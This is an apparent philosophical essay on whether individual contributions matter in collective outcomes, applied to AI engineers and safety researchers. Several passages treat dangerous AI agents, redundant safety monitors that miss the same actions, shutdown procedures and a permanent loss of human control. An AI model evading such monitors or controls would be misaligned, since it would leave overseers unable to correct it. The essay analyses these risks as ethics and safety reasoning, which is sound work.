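Gunnemyr and Touborg (2022), in *Reasons for action*, propose an account that avoids this trouble because it doesn't rely on types of act. On their view, you have a reason to do what makes a good outcome more secure, which means, roughly, that more would have to change for the outcome not to occur. If the good outcome is not going to occur, you have a reason to do what brings it closer to occurring.

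They rely on a principle of moral harmony, which says that if everyone involved in a situation does what they have an objective reason to do, the result will be the best they could have achieved together. So when a group ends up with a worse result than it could have had, at least one member must have failed to act on an objective reason. Three cases show how this principle works and where other views go wrong.

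In Nuclear safety, you and Suzy are engineers at a power plant. You both notice a fault and press a button at the same moment. Either press alone would have shut the reactor down safely, but if neither of you had pressed, there would have been a disaster. If a reason to act required making a difference, neither of you had a reason to press. But the two of you did prevent the disaster, and your positions were identical, so Gunnemyr and Touborg conclude that each of you had a reason.

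In The lake, you and two neighbours are painting your boats. If two or more of you use a cheap, toxic paint, the lake's ecosystem will collapse, and all three of you use it. If you alone had used the safe paint, the lake would still have died. But the three of you could have saved it together, so each of you must have had a reason to use the safe paint. If such a reason existed only when your act would actually cause the good outcome, you would not have had one here.

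Coordination is a counterexample to Nefsky's account. You and Sally are on opposite sides of a wall in a game show. If you both raise your hands at a signal, or both keep them down, you each win a million dollars. Otherwise you win nothing. You both raise your hands. On Nefsky's account you also had a reason to keep your hand down, because Sally might have kept hers down, and then keeping yours down would have helped you both win. Gunnemyr and Touborg find it clear that you had no such reason. Nefsky could reply that this judgement uses information nobody had at the signal, and that you had some reason to choose either option while Sally's choice was open. But that reply is awkward for her, because her objective reasons are supposed to depend on the facts, not on what anyone knows.

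The formal condition fits all three cases. You have a reason to do A rather than B at a time *t* if and only if:

(a) you are able to do A at *t*;

(b) you are able to do B at *t*;

and some pair of outcomes that cannot both occur, O and O*, meets two further conditions:

(c) O is the better of the two;

(d) O is more secure and O* is less secure in the closest possible world where you do A at *t* than in the closest one where you do B.

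A possible world is a complete way that things could have gone, and two worlds are closer the more alike they are at *t*. O's security is positive in worlds where O occurs and negative in worlds where it doesn't. In either case, it depends on the distance to the nearest world where the opposite happens. Only some worlds are relevant, and Gunnemyr and Touborg call these the possibility horizon. The horizon includes at least every combination of choices open to the people involved. Facts that don't depend on anyone's choice normally stay fixed.

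In these examples we can measure distance by counting the people who would have to choose differently. Suppose that in Drops of Water 6,000 others pour and the men get full relief at 9,000 pints.

| Case | What the others do | Good outcome | Security if you contribute | Security if you don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety | Suzy presses her button | Safe shutdown | +2 | +1 |
| The lake | Both neighbours use toxic paint | The lake survives | −1 | −2 |
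| Coordination | Sally raises her hand | You both win | +1 (hand raised) | −1 (hand down) |
| Drops of Water | 6,000 others pour | Full relief | −2,999 | −3,000 |

Your pint also moves the men away from the bad outcome. If their suffering continues unrelieved at 1,000 pints or fewer, then with your pint 5,001 people would have to withdraw their water to bring that about, instead of 5,000. The same reasoning works wherever full relief begins and unrelieved suffering ends, not only at 9,000 and 1,000 pints. Gunnemyr and Touborg compare the donor to someone on an aeroplane approaching a cloud, who is clearly getting nearer to it even though it has no sharp edge. The account therefore doesn't require any single pint to change how a man feels.

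Gunnemyr and Touborg's account also gives fairly plausible results for Fanciullo's devices. In 9,999 Mechanisms, your pint makes relief more secure if the horizon includes the possibility that each device opens or stays shut, but not if it includes only people's choices. They think that hesitation about which horizon to use explains why people's judgements waver. In One Mechanism, you have no reason to pour even if the horizon includes the possibility that the mechanism opens or stays shut, because one thing would have to change to reverse the result with or without your pint. This matches the common judgement without appealing to agency.

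The security account also has gaps. It leaves aside how strong reasons are, so someone has a reason to add a sixth safeguard against the same fault, but perhaps a very slight one. It also gives no rule for deciding who is involved in a situation. If everyone in the city were involved when Nefsky walks down her quiet street, each step she took would bring a deadly crush one person closer, and she would have a reason to stay at home. The account does not need types of act, but it does need a way to measure how close an outcome is. Counting people works for pints, but it is unclear whether a march or a phone call brings a law closer.

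A more basic doubt is whether security matters. If Suzy is definitely going to press her button, it's not obvious why you should care that a disaster would have been one step nearer without you. Many consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, would say you had a reason to press yours only because you didn't know what Suzy would do. Gunnemyr and Touborg have to base their answer on moral harmony, but someone could reject that by holding that you and Suzy together had a reason to make sure one of you pressed.

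A safety researcher who accepts their account can be certain that he isn't pivotal and still have a reason to work. If several teams have built methods that would each catch a dangerous model, his method means that one more would have to fail before a catastrophe could happen. If there are too few such methods, his leaves less for others to do. But his method must do one of these things. If it could not catch anything even if every developer adopted it, it gives him no reason of this kind.

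Gunnemyr and Touborg's account also concerns reasons to do one thing rather than another. They imagine a railway switch that can send a train quickly to the station, send it there slowly, or derail it. You have a reason to choose the slow track rather than the derailment, but no reason to choose it rather than the fast track. Similarly, the researcher may have a reason to write his paper rather than write nothing, but no reason to write it rather than take up a neglected problem where he would do more for safety.

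This account is more demanding than Nefsky's when others refuse to act. In The lake, you have a reason to use the safe paint even if your neighbours are thoroughly unwilling to, because they could. By the same reasoning, a campaigner would have some reason to protest even if she knew everyone else would stay at home. Nefsky's account would give her a weaker reason or none, and most people planning a protest would probably agree with Nefsky.

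### Belonging to the group that succeeds

Gunnemyr and Touborg derive each person's reason from individual choices, whereas participation accounts start from the group. Chris Kutz, as Nefsky describes his view, holds that you take part in what a group does if you act intending to do your part in a joint project. If the donors relieve the men, you can claim to have done it together with the others, and you have a reason to be part of that group even if your pint made no difference.

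On such views, a donor will accept that pouring counts as doing his part only if he already believes that his pint helps, and whether it helps is what he wanted to know. Nefsky calls this the superfluity problem. Kutz sometimes suggests that a donor can do his part by expressing concern or solidarity. But the donor could do that equally well by holding up a banner and keeping his water, so the suggestion gives him no reason to do the specific thing that would relieve the men if enough people did it. Nefsky calls this the disconnect problem.

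Wieland and van Oeveren (2020), in *Participation and Superfluity*, tried to avoid both problems by leaving intentions out. On their view, you participate if your act adds to the underlying dimension, such as the water in the cart, and that dimension causes the outcome because enough others add to it. They hold that you have a reason to participate in groups that benefit people and a reason not to participate in groups that harm them.

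Nefsky answers with two cases in which a contribution is plainly useless. In Vending Machine, three walkers meet the starving hikers beside the machine, which sells four-dollar bars and gives no change. One walker has five dollars, another has ten, and the third has a quarter. The fifteen dollars buys three bars, and adding the quarter doesn't buy a fourth. If adding money to the machine were enough to give someone a moral reason to contribute, the quarter's owner would have one, which is implausible. Nefsky compares the quarter's owner to a fourth walker who has no money and asks to hold the bars for a moment before the hikers get them, so that he can feel part of the rescue.

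The Locks case is about harm. The film character Austin Powers, who cannot swim, is wading in a canal while Dr. Evil and his henchman open the locks to drown him. You slip into the water to save him, and your body raises the level by an amount that could not affect him. On Wieland and van Oeveren's account, you have joined the group that is drowning Powers, and you have some moral reason to stay out of the water, though your reason to rescue him is stronger. Nefsky finds this plainly wrong. She concludes that adding to the underlying dimension looks morally important in Drops of Water only because we tacitly assume that the pint is useful.

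Even if participating were important in itself, a donor could satisfy the account by adding a single drop, because Wieland and van Oeveren hold that everyone who adds something participates equally. He would also have the same reason to give in Certain Water as in Drops of Water. Anyone who thinks, as Nefsky does, that the reason should be stronger while the men's fate is open must reject that result.

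Wieland revised the account in *Participation and Degrees*, which distinguishes groups that actually cause harm, groups that may turn out large enough to do so, and groups that would cause harm only if more people joined than will. A small party with plenty of space is an example of the last kind, since it would spread a virus only if many more guests came. According to Nefsky, Wieland no longer thinks that such merely possible groups give anyone a reason, and he holds that the reason grows with the likelihood that the group will bring about the outcome. That answers her quiet street case, but it makes the reason strongest when the outcome is inevitable. Nefsky allows that this might suit George's problem about chemical weapons, but not the case of the thirsty men.

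The debate has continued since her 2023 paper. *Participation and Collective Harm* (2024) proposes a new answer to Parfit's question of who counts as a member when a group acts together, and presents it as useful to the helping view as well. A clear test of membership could help settle which acts are of the same type, though it would also have to handle cases like the quarter and the rescuer in the canal.

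A safety researcher who is sure that he isn't pivotal can easily count as a participant on Wieland and van Oeveren's original terms, and this gives him little guidance. If his paper adds anything to what people know about controlling AI, and the group succeeds, he belongs to the group that prevents a catastrophe. But so does someone who publishes a trivial variation on a known result, and both would still have their reason to publish if a catastrophe had already become impossible. Kutz's account fits a research team better, because the members share a project and rely on one another. Nefsky accepts that reasons of this kind can add to a reason that comes from the outcome. For example, a researcher might owe it to his colleagues to finish his part of a test that developers are going to use. If nobody could use the test, finishing it would be at most a kindness to his colleagues.

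## Causing and preventing: does the same test apply to both?

Nefsky's idea of helping covers both doing something, such as giving the water that the thirsty men need, and refraining from something, such as using the toxic boat paint that threatens the lake. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes people who help to limit climate change by refraining from driving and flying. She also applies the idea to groups that are doing harm. In the canal case, she allows that if your body in the water could push things further toward Powers drowning, you would have some reason to stay out, whatever your intentions.

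People who work on AI may help cause a catastrophe or help prevent one. An engineer who builds more powerful systems has an excuse if a catastrophe would happen without her work, and a safety researcher has one if it would be prevented without his. Whether the two excuses are always both good or both bad depends on exactly what we compare.

### Acting and refraining

The simplest comparison is between doing something dangerous and refraining from that same thing. Suppose that ten companies run AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human help. Each company decides whether to let its agents work online without supervision. The people who defend computer networks can cope with the unsupervised agents of six companies but not with those of seven. Let X be letting one's agents work unsupervised, and let C be the catastrophe that follows if seven or more companies do it.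 On Nefsky's conditions, X-ing can help cause C only if two things are true when a company decides:

- A1: C might fail to occur, at least partly because too few companies X.
- A2: C might occur, at least partly because enough companies X.

A company that supervises its agents refrains from X-ing. Refraining can help prevent C only if:

- R1: The absence of C might fail to come about, at least partly because too few companies refrain.
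- R2: The absence of C might come about, at least partly because enough companies refrain.

The absence of C fails to occur exactly when C occurs. Each company either X-es or refrains, so if three or fewer refrain, seven or more X. R1 therefore describes the same possibility as A2. If four or more refrain, six or fewer X, so R2 describes the same possibility as A1. The two pairs of conditions are the same, so letting agents loose can help cause C in exactly the situations where supervising them can help prevent it.

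For example, if four companies have irrevocably committed to supervision, C can no longer occur. A fifth company can then neither help cause C by releasing its agents nor help prevent it by supervising them. The verdicts also match if seven companies have already released agents they cannot recall, because C is then certain whatever the other three do.

This derivation is original to this report, is based on Nefsky's definition, and assumes a fixed set of possible contributors. Suppose six of the ten companies let their agents run unsupervised and four do not, so there is no catastrophe. Then ten new companies start up and split the same way. Now twelve companies have unsupervised agents, and C occurs even though twice as many companies refrain as before. Four refusals were enough among ten companies, but fourteen are needed among twenty. The conditions for causing and preventing C match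 again once we count all twenty, but a company that relied on the old number would wrongly conclude that its own restraint was unnecessary.

The derivation also assumes that refraining can be a cause. Someone might object that a company that keeps its agents supervised has merely not done something, which can't cause anything. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Causation as Influence*, holds that absences can be causes, as when a lack of food causes hunger. He admits that there are then far more causes than we would normally mention, since the absence of nerve gas in the air is keeping us all alive right now. He explains that we don't mention them because a statement can be true but too obvious or irrelevant to be worth making.

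A bakery that runs no AI agents has not released any, but it would be strange to thank it for helping to prevent the catastrophe. Fixing the set of contributors handles this case more directly than Lewis does, because the bakery had no agents to release and so never faced the choice. Someone who rejects all causation by absence, however, will say that the engineer can help cause a catastrophe but can never help prevent one just by staying away from the work. On that view, the test applies differently to acting and refraining.

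### Building a system and making it safe

Refraining from building a dangerous system is different from doing safety research. A shortage of engineers might keep the system from existing, and a shortage of safety researchers might leave it uncontrolled. Either shortage can occur with or without the other, so there are four combinations. The match between acting and refraining therefore doesn't extend to capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful, and safety research.

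| Could capabilities work help cause C? | Could safety research help prevent C? | A state of affairs in which this is true |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nobody yet knows how to build a dangerous system or how to control one. Either project could fail for lack of researchers. |
| Yes | No | A dangerous system needs a breakthrough that may never come. Reliable methods of control already exist, but the companies refuse to use them, and no further research would change their minds. |
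| No | Yes | Several companies have the design, money and staff to build a dangerous system, and at least one will do so whoever joins or leaves. Nobody yet knows how to control it, though more research might find a way in time. |
| No | No | Models that anyone can download could help terrorists make a biological weapon, and stronger models would not add to the danger. Suppliers of the materials know how to screen their customers, but no law requires them to. |

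Neither a catastrophe nor safety is certain in any of these situations. In the last one, more capabilities work would not raise the chance of a catastrophe and more safety research would not lower it, but someone could still help to prevent one by campaigning for a law on screening.

In the third situation, "someone else will build it" is true but "someone else will make it safe" is false. This could happen because companies earn money from powerful systems but may earn little or nothing from research that mainly protects people who are not their customers. Also, if a single uncontrolled system is enough for a catastrophe, only one company has to build it, but preventing the catastrophe requires every company with a system that powerful to keep it under control.

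Suppose five companies each have an independent 90% chance of building a dangerous system. The chance that at least one builds it is 99.999%. If all five build one, and each has an independent 90% chance of controlling it, the chance that all succeed is only about 59%. An engineer at one of these companies could therefore be almost certain that someone else will build the system, but much less confident that every company will keep it safe.

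But research can spread, so the safety researcher may be easier to replace than this suggests. If one team publishes a good method of control, all five companies can use it, and if that team hadn't found it, another might have. "Someone else will make it safe" therefore combines two claims, that somebody will find a method and that every company will use it. The researcher should doubt the one his own skills could help make true. If other teams will surely find the method but some companies will ignore it, the world may be short of people who can make it cheap and easy to adopt, or who can get a law passed that requires it.

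Safety research may be as replaceable as engineering in some areas. Some alignment researchers expect that companies will align their models on tasks that people can check anyway. If they are right, the third row applies only to tasks that people can't check.

These distinctions matter to an engineer who is thinking of leaving her job to do safety research. She would stop one kind of work and start another, so the two changes need to be assessed separately. If both kinds of work are non-superfluous, leaving can help and so can her new job. In the second situation, all the benefit comes from leaving, and she would do as much to prevent the catastrophe by retiring. In the third, leaving doesn't help by itself, and all the benefit comes from what she does next.

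Some work belongs to both types. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it easier to control and also more useful, which brings in money for building stronger models. When the outcome is open in both respects, a researcher who develops such a method could help cause a catastrophe and could help prevent one. Both can be true because Nefsky's conditions concern what might happen. But to decide whether to do the work, the researcher has to estimate which effect is likely to be larger, and the conditions don't determine that.

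### A later or milder catastrophe

The four verdicts depend on C covering any catastrophe, whatever its size and whenever it happens. Someone who can't help to prevent catastrophe altogether might still help to delay one or make it less severe. Climate change is an example. Nefsky points out that serious harm will come whatever we do, but its extent depends enormously on future emissions. She contrasts this with an imaginary closed case in which the worst is already certain.

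In the third row of the table, at least one company will build the dangerous system whoever joins or leaves, but who joins may affect how soon. If the project is short of skilled staff, an engineer who joins could help it finish a year earlier. If safety researchers could have used that year to find a way of controlling the system, her work may not be superfluous to whether there is a catastrophe. A catastrophe might fail to occur partly because too few people worked on the system for the company to finish before the researchers did, which would turn the third row into the first. So the engineer can excuse herself by saying "someone else will build it" only if someone else would build it about as soon, or if nobody would make good use of the delay.

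A contribution can also make a catastrophe smaller without preventing it. In the second row, companies refuse to use the methods of control that exist, so research on better ones can't prevent the catastrophe. But research on how to shut down a runaway system within hours could still reduce the number of deaths. This works less well for the other kind of AI catastrophe, a permanent loss of human control, because humanity either eventually recovers control or doesn't. There may be no mild version of that outcome, though people can postpone it and perhaps affect how badly the systems treat them afterwards.

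Oddly, someone who delays a catastrophe may also be a cause of the later one. Doctors treated the wounds of the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly so that he would live long enough to hang. Lewis counts the doctors, along with the judge and the hangman, as joint causes of the death Kelly actually died. By the same reasoning, a researcher whose work put off a catastrophe from 2035 to 2045 would be one of the causes of the catastrophe of 2045.

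Nefsky's conditions give the same strange result if we apply them to an outcome as narrow as "a catastrophe in 2045". That outcome might fail to occur partly for lack of work that delays catastrophes, because the catastrophe would then have come in 2035. So the researcher could help to cause it. Lewis explains that we hesitate over such cases because an act can cause one version of an outcome while preventing another. The researcher gave people ten more years, and we should not blame him for his part in the later date. We should use the test to compare the outcome an act could help bring about with the one that would otherwise replace it. This also rules out trivial changes, since almost anything an engineer does might bring a catastrophe forward by a second, and nobody has a reason to care about that difference.

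### Safeguards with a backup

Prevention work often adds one safeguard to several others, so a researcher may wonder whether his own prevents anything. Michael McDermott, whose *Redundant causation* (1995) proposes a repair to Lewis's theory of causation, invented an example that Lewis discusses. A fielder catches a ball. Just beyond his hand is a high, thick, sturdy wall, and beyond the wall is a window. Did the fielder prevent the ball from breaking the window?

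People are drawn to both answers. Between them, the fielder and the wall kept the window safe, and the ball never reached the wall, so it must have been the fielder. But the window would have been safe even if he hadn't caught the ball. Lewis adopts the suggestion in Collins's *Preemptive Prevention* that our answer depends on how far-fetched we think it is that the ball could have got past the wall. We credit the fielder if we take seriously the possibility that it would have gone over the top or smashed through, and otherwise we say that the window was never in danger. Lewis thinks that either answer is legitimate.

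Lewis treats an example from Ned Hall in the same way. Billy and Hillary are flying two fighter planes that escort a bomber. Billy shoots down an enemy interceptor, which Hillary would have hit if he had missed. Hall argues that Billy would clearly be a cause of the bomber's success if Hillary weren't there, and that her presence only adds an alternative that plays no active part. Lewis finds this defensible, provided we don't ignore the possibility of the interceptor evading both planes. That is easier to imagine than a ball passing through a thick wall, which may be why Billy seems to deserve more credit than the fielder.

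Nefsky's conditions depend on the same possibility. The catch could help to keep the window whole only if the window might break partly for lack of a catch. If the wall can't fail, the window can't break, and the catch is superfluous. A leaking ship is a clearer example because many people contribute. The passengers scoop out water with buckets, but the ship also has infallible pumps that will start automatically just before it is too late. If the passengers remove enough water in time, the pumps never start, and each bucketful is part of what keeps the ship afloat. But nobody helps to save the ship, because the pumps would have kept it from sinking anyway.

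We therefore can't conclude that the passengers were useful just because the pumps never ran. Similarly, suppose a safety researcher's method catches a dangerous fault in a model before its release, and the company never has to use its emergency shutdown. The researcher can rightly say that his method was the one that worked, but whether it helped to prevent a catastrophe depends on whether the shutdown might have failed.

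Any real safeguard can fail. If the pumps fail in one sinking out of ten, the ship might go down partly for lack of bailing, so the passengers have a good reason to bail. If the pumps fail once in a million sinkings, the passengers could still help, but on Nefsky's view their reason is much weaker. A safety researcher therefore needs to know how reliable the other safeguards are, but nobody can be very sure how a shutdown procedure will perform against a system more capable than any it has been tested on. That uncertainty makes it harder for him to dismiss his work as redundant.

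Our judgment is clearer when a harmful act has a backup. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, hardly anyone would deny that Suzy broke it, even though Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later. Lewis calls her throw much more of a cause than Billy's because changing her aim or the weight of her rock would have changed how the bottle shattered, while the same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference.

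An unbroken window has no such details, and Lewis says that one absence can't differ slightly from another. The window looks the same whether the fielder or the wall protected it. If an AI system caused a catastrophe, investigators could try to trace the damage to the company that released it, and that company could not avoid blame by showing that a rival would have released a similar system a week later. If no catastrophe happens, there is no damage to help investigators work out which safeguard prevented it, so people can easily credit the backup.

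We therefore treat causing and preventing differently in ordinary judgements of who did what, even though Nefsky's test applies to both in the same way. If Billy's rock was certain to break the bottle, Suzy's throw was superfluous to whether it broke, just as the catch was superfluous if the wall was certain to hold. Her throw caused the breakage without helping in Nefsky's sense. An engineer whose company releases the dangerous system a week before its rival is in Suzy's position. On Nefsky's test, the engineer's excuse may be as good as the safety researcher's, but few people would accept it as readily, perhaps because they think harming is worse than failing to prevent harm.

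Two safeguards can also work at the same moment, as when two monitoring programs both block the same dangerous action. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer distinguishes two views of redundant causes: individualism, which counts each of them as a cause, and collectivism, which counts only the group. He notes that there has been little substantive discussion of which view to choose, and that several theorists, including McDermott, have favoured individualism on the basis of intuition. Nefsky may not need to choose, because she requires only that an act could be part of what causes the outcome, and each program is part of the pair that blocks the action.

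A backup that is never used is harder to credit with helping. If the fielder always catches the ball, the wall never protects the window. But when the builder put up the wall, the fielder might still have dropped a catch, and the window might then have broken partly for lack of a wall. So on Nefsky's account, the builder had a reason to build the wall, though it never ended up helping. On Gunnemyr and Touborg's account, the wall also did some good from the start by making the window more secure.

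How much a second safeguard adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose that two monitoring programs each miss one dangerous action in ten. If their failures are independent, one action in a hundred gets past both. If both programs learned from the same examples and miss the same actions, one in ten still gets through, so the second program adds nothing. A researcher who builds another safeguard should therefore find out what the existing ones miss, because a safeguard that catches only what they are certain to catch adds no protection.

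## Whether the reasons to prevent weigh as much as the reasons not to harm

Nefsky's test gives matching verdicts on taking a dangerous step and refraining from it, but that doesn't make the two reasons equally strong. People may have a much stronger reason not to help cause a catastrophe than to help prevent one. Closed cases are the easiest place to look for a difference, because nobody in them can affect the outcome, so any reason that remains must come from something other than affecting it.

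### Harm that will come anyway

Williams imagined George, a chemist with a doctorate, poor health and small children, whose wife has to go out to work to support the family. George is offered a decently paid job researching chemical and biological warfare, which he opposes. His rival for the job has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research with more zeal. Someone who judges acts only by their results would tell George to take the job. Williams thought this advice ignored the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do.

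In the version of Parfit's Harmless Torturers that Nefsky uses, a victim is wired to a machine with a thousand settings, and each of a thousand torturers turns the dial up by one. The victim can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but is in excruciating pain by the last one. Each torturer can therefore say that the pain would have been just as bad without his turn. The full harm is already inevitable when the last torturer acts, but Nefsky finds it intuitive that even he has at least some moral reason not to turn the dial.

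She has no clear intuition that you should add your pint in Certain Water, where a machine will fill the cart anyway. She also has no clear intuition that it would be wrong to drive a gas-guzzling SUV in her imaginary case where the worst of climate change is certain, although she grants that people who think so might be right. The driver adds to a cause of harm just as the last torturer does, so the difference between causing and preventing harm can't fully explain her intuitions. Her climate case therefore doesn't fit the view that, once an outcome is settled, we have a reason not to join in harm but no reason to join in doing good.

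Perhaps it matters that the torturers are trying to hurt someone, whereas the driver only wants to get to the shops. George is closer to the torturers, because the laboratory develops weapons. An engineer who makes AI models more capable is harder to classify. She is more like the driver in that a catastrophe would be a side effect her company hopes to avoid. But far fewer people can do her work, and her share in a new model is much larger than a driver's share in global warming.

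Parfit tried to explain such cases with a principle that treats harm and benefit alike. An act that harms nobody can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Likewise, an act that benefits nobody can be what someone ought to do because it belongs to a set of acts that together benefit people. Nefsky objects that each torturer can ask why his act belongs to the harmful set if it makes no difference. Parfit added principles about which acts belong, but later admitted that they excluded the acts he wanted to include.

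Kutz's account of accountability supports a weaker claim. Two friends go for a picnic, and while one fetches the drinks, the other ruins a flower bed by spreading the blanket over it. The one who fetched the drinks did nothing wrong, but Kutz thinks he still owes the gardener some response, because the picnic was his too. Similarly, an engineer might owe something to the victims of her company's system even if her own work changed nothing. Nefsky doubts that this shows what is wrong with turning the dial, since a torturer who refrains only to avoid owing an apology is thinking about himself rather than the victim.

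Nefsky separates the problem of collective impact from the question of why anyone should avoid being a cause of inevitable harm. In her 2023 paper, she adds that people who confuse the two resist her account for the wrong reason. Suppose A is certain to shoot B dead, and C could fire at the same moment without making B's death more painful. It is puzzling why C shouldn't fire, but the puzzle doesn't depend on large numbers of people, and it disappears if B might otherwise live. Nefsky thinks one theory is unlikely to solve both problems, because she expects our reasons to be stronger when the outcome is open.

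An engineer convinced that a catastrophe is inevitable therefore loses the reason to quit that comes from helping to prevent it, but she keeps whatever reason George has. A safety researcher with the same conviction has no obvious equivalent of George's reason. Not wanting a hand in a disaster that nobody can stop is understandable, but he has no rescue to take part in. If he is convinced instead that AI will be safe whatever he does, he is in Certain Water and can do something else. So certainty about the outcome gives the researcher a better excuse than it gives the engineer, but neither has the evidence to be certain.

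### Prevention at very poor odds

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on aligning AI, announced that its new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the post as ostensibly an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, and that even doubling its chances of survival would only take them from 0% to 0%. According to TIME (2023), he had "admitted defeat". If there were no chance of survival, nobody would have a reason of Nefsky's kind to go on working.

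But Yudkowsky urged people to keep working, and his definition of dignity shows that he did not mean a chance of exactly zero. He measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of survival. With base-2 logarithms, each doubling of the odds adds one bit. A project that raises the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about one bit, though both figures round to 0%. If the chance were exactly zero, doubling it would change nothing, so there would be no dignity to gain.

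In the case Yudkowsky describes, the outcome is therefore nearly settled, and he seems to have thought that some kinds of work had less chance of changing it than others. In a 2024 account of its strategy, MIRI said that policy and communications likely took priority over research. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* quotes Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, which calls the situation "not hopeless" because people can still prevent the creation of a superintelligence. An alignment researcher and a campaigner for a halt could both accept Yudkowsky's whole outlook and still have reasons of quite different strength for doing their work.

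The researcher's reason would be weak on Nefsky's view because the outcome is almost settled, though the stakes would strengthen it somewhat. Gunnemyr and Touborg are closer to the spirit of the post in holding that we have a reason to bring a good outcome nearer even when it isn't going to occur. Hindriks argues in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands* that an obligation requires more than this, and that people are obliged to contribute only if the prospect of helping is good enough and they can sufficiently raise the probability of success. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's odds could therefore have a reason to work on alignment and still do nothing wrong by stopping.

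Log odds are also a poor guide to how much good a project does. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% adds about one bit, and so does raising it from 80% to 90%, but the second improvement is ten times as likely to prevent a catastrophe. Log odds can even favour the worse of two plans. Suppose one plan is sure to give a 2% chance of survival, while another is equally likely to give 0.5% or 4%. The second plan is better because its average chance of survival is 2.25%, but the first has the higher average log odds, by about half a bit. Log odds are therefore best suited to a person choosing among small improvements, who would otherwise lose heart because none of them noticeably changes the percentages.

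Not everyone agrees that it keeps people from losing heart. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, another member of the forum where Yudkowsky posted accepts the goal of raising the log odds but finds the slogan depressing, since "dying with dignity" normally refers to terminally ill patients who accept death. The writer mentions a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from constantly hearing that every plan will fail. The writer proposes an alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which a losing player works out which cards could still save the game, called "outs", and plays so as to win if one of them turns up.

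Critics answered that a card player can often list the outs, whereas people working on AI don't know what theirs are. Someone who stakes everything on the one out he has thought of may ruin others he never noticed. One critic added that it is far easier to devise a plan that does huge damage than one that solves the problem, so a few reckless readers could outweigh many sensible ones. The author replied that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, citing the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. The example isn't very reassuring, because the sect killed people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway.

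Yudkowsky also warned against lying or other wrongdoing as a way to save the world, arguing that it would not work. The harm would be nearly certain and the rescue very unlikely. That argument should persuade even someone who cares only about results. Many people would add that such plans are wrong partly because harming people is worse than failing to save them.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Philosophers call this the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Someone who pushes a man into a river harms him, and someone who walks past while he drowns allows the harm. People who think the distinction matters claim that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing an equal harm, but not that walking past is all right.

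Philippa Foot argued that people's right not to suffer interference is generally stronger than their right to assistance, and that this explains why most people judge two rescues differently. In one, you are driving to save five people from the rising tide when you learn that another person is in danger elsewhere. You can't save everyone, so you carry on to the five, and the one dies. In the other, a man lies trapped on the road, and you can reach the five only by driving over him. One person dies and five live in both cases, yet most people think you may carry on in the first and must stop in the second.

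James Rachels argued against the distinction between killing and letting die in 1975 by comparing two cases. Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath. Jones has the same motive and the same plan, but as he comes in, his cousin slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands ready to push the boy's head back under if necessary, and watches him drown. Rachels thought that if killing were worse in itself than letting die, Jones would have behaved less badly than Smith, which hardly anyone believes.

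Defenders reply that Jones was willing to kill, and that we condemn him for that. Kagan, himself a critic of the distinction, objected more generally that a factor can matter in some situations without adding the same amount of wrongness in every one. A single pair of cases where it seems to make no difference therefore doesn't show that it never does. The same caution applies to Foot's rescues, which are also a single pair.

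If the distinction between doing harm and failing to prevent it does matter, an engineer who helps to build a dangerous system has a stronger reason to stop than an equally able outsider has to take up safety research, even if each choice would change the risk by the same amount. How much stronger is unclear, because the engineer contributes to a system that may never hurt anyone, and others decide whether to release it and how to use it. The outsider might still have the stronger reason overall if she could do much more for safety than the engineer could by leaving, since almost everyone who accepts the distinction agrees that the amount of harm matters too.

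People in prevention work sometimes do more than allow harm when they fail. Suppose a company employs a safety researcher to check its model, and he finds a dangerous fault and says nothing. The company then releases the model, relying on his check, and people die. Few people would call him a bystander, even though he didn't build the model.

### Duties that leave room for choice

Kant contrasted imperfect duties, such as the duty to help others, with perfect ones, such as the duty not to make promises you intend to break. A perfect duty holds on every occasion, so keeping your other promises never entitles you to make a false one. An imperfect duty leaves you free to choose whom to help and when, as long as you do enough over time. Not harming seems like a perfect duty and helping like an imperfect one, which would suggest that the engineer has no latitude and the safety researcher has plenty.

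Nefsky's view of driving and flying doesn't fit that scheme, because it treats a duty not to add to a harm as imperfect. In her 2021 paper on climate change and individual obligations, she argues for it by posing a dilemma for philosophers who judge each drive by its expected harm. If the expected harm of a Sunday drive is too small to make it wrong, the same is true every Sunday, and nobody has any duty to drive less. If it is large enough, nearly all driving for pleasure is forbidden. Both conclusions are hard to believe. A duty to refrain often enough avoids them, because it doesn't have to give the same answer about every similar drive.

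The torturer has no such freedom. Staying at home on Monday doesn't permit him to turn the dial on Tuesday. One explanation is that almost everything we do produces emissions, so refraining altogether would mean giving up most of an ordinary life, whereas the torturer would give up nothing worth keeping. If that is right, the latitude a duty allows depends on how much we would have to give up to comply every time, and a duty not to harm can allow some latitude.

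A career in AI development falls between these two cases. Someone who leaves might lose her income or her right to stay in the country, which is a reason to allow her some latitude. But a career contains only a few large choices, unlike the thousands of small ones a driver makes over the years. An engineer who turns down one dangerous project and accepts the next can hardly claim that she refrained half of the time, because the second project may do all the harm by itself. It is more reasonable to allow her latitude over types of work. She could stay at the company and work on reading medical scans, for example, while refusing to build agents that act without supervision.

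A better argument for giving prevention more latitude is that a person can refrain from every dangerous project at once but doesn't have time to join every effort to prevent harm. Someone who spends his life on AI safety has to leave malaria and nuclear weapons largely to others. Because this argument depends only on the limits of a person's time, it holds even if doing harm and allowing it are morally equivalent.

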